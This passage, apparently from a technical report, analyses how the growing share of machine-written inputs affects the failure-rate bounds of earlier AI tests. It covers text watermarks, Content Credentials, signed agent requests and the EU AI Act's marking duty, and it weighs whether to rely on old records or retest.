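If a group is missing from the old tests, there is no failure rate to reweight, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 100%. Suppose a chatbot passed 1,000 test conversations with people, and AI agents later make up 2% of those it talks to. The upper bound on its overall failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 2.3%, and more tests with people can't bring it below 2%. Testing 60 conversations with agents lowers it to about 0.4% if none fails. Once someone notices a small new group, it therefore needs only a few tests.

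Machine-written text can also change while still counting as the same group. If the 50 machine-written inputs in the example came from 2024 models, and newer models write half of the machine-written text in today's mix, then 20% of that mix is strictly untested. Treating the newer text as wholly unknown is probably too pessimistic for a model that looks up facts, but quite reasonable for one that negotiates, given how much the weaker seller lost to a stronger buyer in Liang and Xu's experiments. Recording which model wrote each test input at least lets the operator see when the text within the group has changed.

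Reweighting also assumes that each input acts independently of the others, which often isn't true in long exchanges. The role loss that Shekkizhar and colleagues observed began after seven or eight turns on average, so a record of five-turn conversations would mostly miss it, whatever the mix of inputs. In the simulations by Druck and Smith, what the model read in each round depended on what it had written before. Such a loop has no fixed f_M to carry over, so the tester has to run the whole loop again.

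The rule of three applies only to independent inputs, so repeated exchanges affect it too. If the 50 machine-written inputs were messages from only ten conversations, and messages in the same conversation tend to fail together, the evidence is closer to what ten independent inputs would provide than 50. The exact bound for ten is 26%.

### Watermarks in text

Each step so far requires knowing which inputs are machine-written, and detectors can only estimate this from the wording. Labels that the generating system adds are more reliable where they exist.

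When a language model has several suitable next words, it normally uses a random number to choose between them. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a watermark that uses a secret key and the few preceding words to make the choice instead. Readers can't see the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the words fit it. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

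A simplified watermark shows why length matters. Suppose the key gives every candidate word a score of 0 or 1, and words scoring 1 make up 60% of the choices in watermarked text but 50% in human text. Over 25 choices, chance typically shifts that share by ten percentage points, so even the key's owner can't reliably tell the two apart. Over 400 choices, chance typically shifts it by 2.5 points, and a human text would reach 60% about once in 30,000 times. By comparison, Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of old English web pages as machine-written.

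A watermark requires free choices between words. Factual passages offer fewer of these choices, and code offers fewer still. Anthropic therefore expects a negligible effect on the code itself, though comments can carry a watermark. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a human draft, it may change too little for the watermark to be detected. Light editing by a person probably leaves some of the watermark in place, but a complete rewrite removes it. Anthropic's key identifies only Claude's text, since other companies have their own keys or methods.

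Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models that now watermark their text. For six of them, the watermark is less reliable when a developer changes the settings that control how the model samples words. Few operators can check text for these watermarks yet, because Anthropic's detection service is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and for selected companies that have to check their own Claude output.

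Wider access would also help correct detectors. Pages with a confirmed watermark would give researchers an up-to-date sample of known machine-written text, and they could estimate a detector's current sensitivity from the proportion of those pages it flags. The estimate would apply to long, lightly edited text from companies that use watermarks, but could be wrong for other text.

A company could also check the pages its model retrieves against its own key. This would measure how much of the model's own writing those pages contain, which no outside detector can do well. It wouldn't show whether the pages answer the model's current question.

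### Signed records and signed requests

Content Credentials are signed notes in a file's metadata that record how the file was made. They use an open format called C2PA. Claude attaches them to supported files such as PNG and JPEG images. Camera makers use the same format, so a credential can also be evidence that an image is a photograph. Any compatible tool can read a credential without a secret key. However, taking a screenshot or changing the file's format can remove it, and text pasted into a message has no metadata to hold one. Credentials are useful for a model that receives images but of little use for web text.

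For agents, the nearest equivalent is Web Bot Auth, a scheme for signing automated requests. The working group behind it planned to submit the standard for approval by the end of April 2026, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, but *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) still presented it as a draft in September. Signing is optional, and Arkose found that few agents have a verified identity so far.

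A valid signature proves that the holder of a key published at a certain web address signed the request. It doesn't prove who operates the agent or whether a customer authorized it, and an ordinary crawler without a language model can sign in the same way. The signature also doesn't have to cover the body of the request, where the text of a chat message would normally be. An operator can use signatures to recognize a known agent across visits, but can't assume that unsigned visitors are people.

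### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can read. This requirement took effect on August 2, 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market had until December 2, according to the law firm Steptoe, which means few operators can have seen its full effect yet.

A code of practice sets out one way to comply with the marking duty. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), its main rules for text require signatories to watermark any passage longer than 200 tokens and, by February 2, 2027, to make their detection systems work together. Someone checking a page then wouldn't have to try each company's detector in turn. For an operator who wants to monitor a model's inputs, that deadline may matter more than the start of the marking duty.

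According to the European Commission's list, 103 organizations had signed the part of the code for providers by November 18. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, whose chatbot writes Grokipedia, isn't on the list, and neither are DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. Signing is voluntary, but the law still requires companies that serve the EU without signing to show that they mark their output adequately in another way. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can leave the watermark out.

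The law is meant to inform people, so it exempts much of what only machines read. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) exclude source code, agents' web requests, and messages between agents that no person sees. They also exclude very short outputs, translations and minor edits, but summaries and substantial rewrites need a mark. Providers can choose to mark exempt text too. Claude's watermark, for example, applies to translations because Claude chooses every word. One company may therefore mark a kind of page that another leaves unmarked.

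Older text will also stay unlabelled, because Silicon Canals reports that companies don't have to label content that was available before August 2. That exemption covers nearly all the machine-written pages that Visokay and colleagues found in their August snapshot. The Act does require visible labels on some published text, but only if it concerns a matter of public interest and appears without human editorial oversight (Euronews, 2026), so an article that an editor has reviewed needs none.

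| Label | Status in early December 2026 | What stays unlabelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text watermark | In use on 19 Claude models, with limited access to detection | Short or heavily rewritten text, most code, text by models without a watermark |
| Content Credentials | In use for supported files | Pasted text, screenshots, converted files |
| Signed agent requests | Draft standard, already in use at Cloudflare | Agents that don't sign, the person or company behind an agent |
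| EU marking duty | In force for new and existing systems | Code, messages between agents, older text, light edits |

These labels are better at confirming that an input is machine-written than at ruling it out. The labeled share of a model's inputs is therefore a lower limit on the machine-written share. It will probably rise in 2027 just because more systems add labels, and an operator who mistakes that rise for a change in the input mix will retest for the wrong reason. For code and messages between agents, operators need other records, such as the project's history and their own logs.

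### Arguments for and against relying on the old record

People who trust the earlier results can point out that recent tests already contain plenty of machine-written text. By Visokay and colleagues' estimate, 1,000 suitable web pages collected at random in August 2026 would include about 240 machine-written ones. If the model failed on none of the pages, the bound at a 40% share would be 3 × 0.4/240, or 0.5%, instead of 2.4%. Many tests of agents also contain machine-written text because a model plays the customer.

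They can add that the mix changes slowly compared with how long a model stays in use. At the recent pace, the machine-written share of existing pages rises by about eight percentage points a year. Even if the failure rate were ten points higher on machine-written pages than on human-written ones, a year's rise would add only 0.8 points to the overall failure rate. Ross and colleagues measured a gap close to zero for factual questions.

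Such results can tighten the bound a great deal. Suppose an operator with only 50 machine-written test inputs is willing to assume that the model fails on machine inputs at most k times as often as on human ones. At a 40% share, the bound becomes

F ≤ 3 · (0.6 + 0.4k) / (950 + 50k)

| Assumption about machine-written inputs | Upper bound at a 40% share |
| --- | --- |
| They fail no more often than human ones (k = 1) | 0.3% |
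| At most twice as often (k = 2) | 0.4% |
| At most ten times as often (k = 10) | 0.95% |
| No assumption | 2.4% |

Much of the disagreement is therefore about k. An operator who is confident that k is at most 2 has little reason to retest.

The case against relying on the old record is that the experiments with small effects don't limit k for the failures that matter most. Ross and colleagues used faithful paraphrases, whereas real machine-written pages can contain invented claims. Effects were also much larger when models had to choose between options, as with the product descriptions that Laurito and colleagues tested. A test of 2,391 questions can detect a fall in average accuracy, but it provides almost no information about a dangerous action that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. Machine-written inputs could make that action ten times as likely without visibly changing the score.

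Old tests may contain machine-written text and still be hard to reuse. If nobody recorded which pages contained it, the tester can't calculate a separate failure rate for those pages (the 240 in the example), and a detector will mislabel some of them. A simulated customer is also a poor substitute for a stranger's agent that bargains, so a test with many simulated conversations may include none with such an agent.

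For a model that answers factual questions from reliable sources, there is good evidence that k is close to 1, and the earlier test results are probably sufficient for ordinary errors. For a model that screens applicants or negotiates, assuming a low k would contradict much of what researchers have measured. Retesting is better in those cases, and often takes little work because a model can write the inputs or play the counterpart. Testing for rare failures takes more work. To support a bound of 0.01% on the failure rate when 40% of inputs are machine-written, an operator needs 12,000 machine-written inputs and 18,000 human-written ones, all without a failure.
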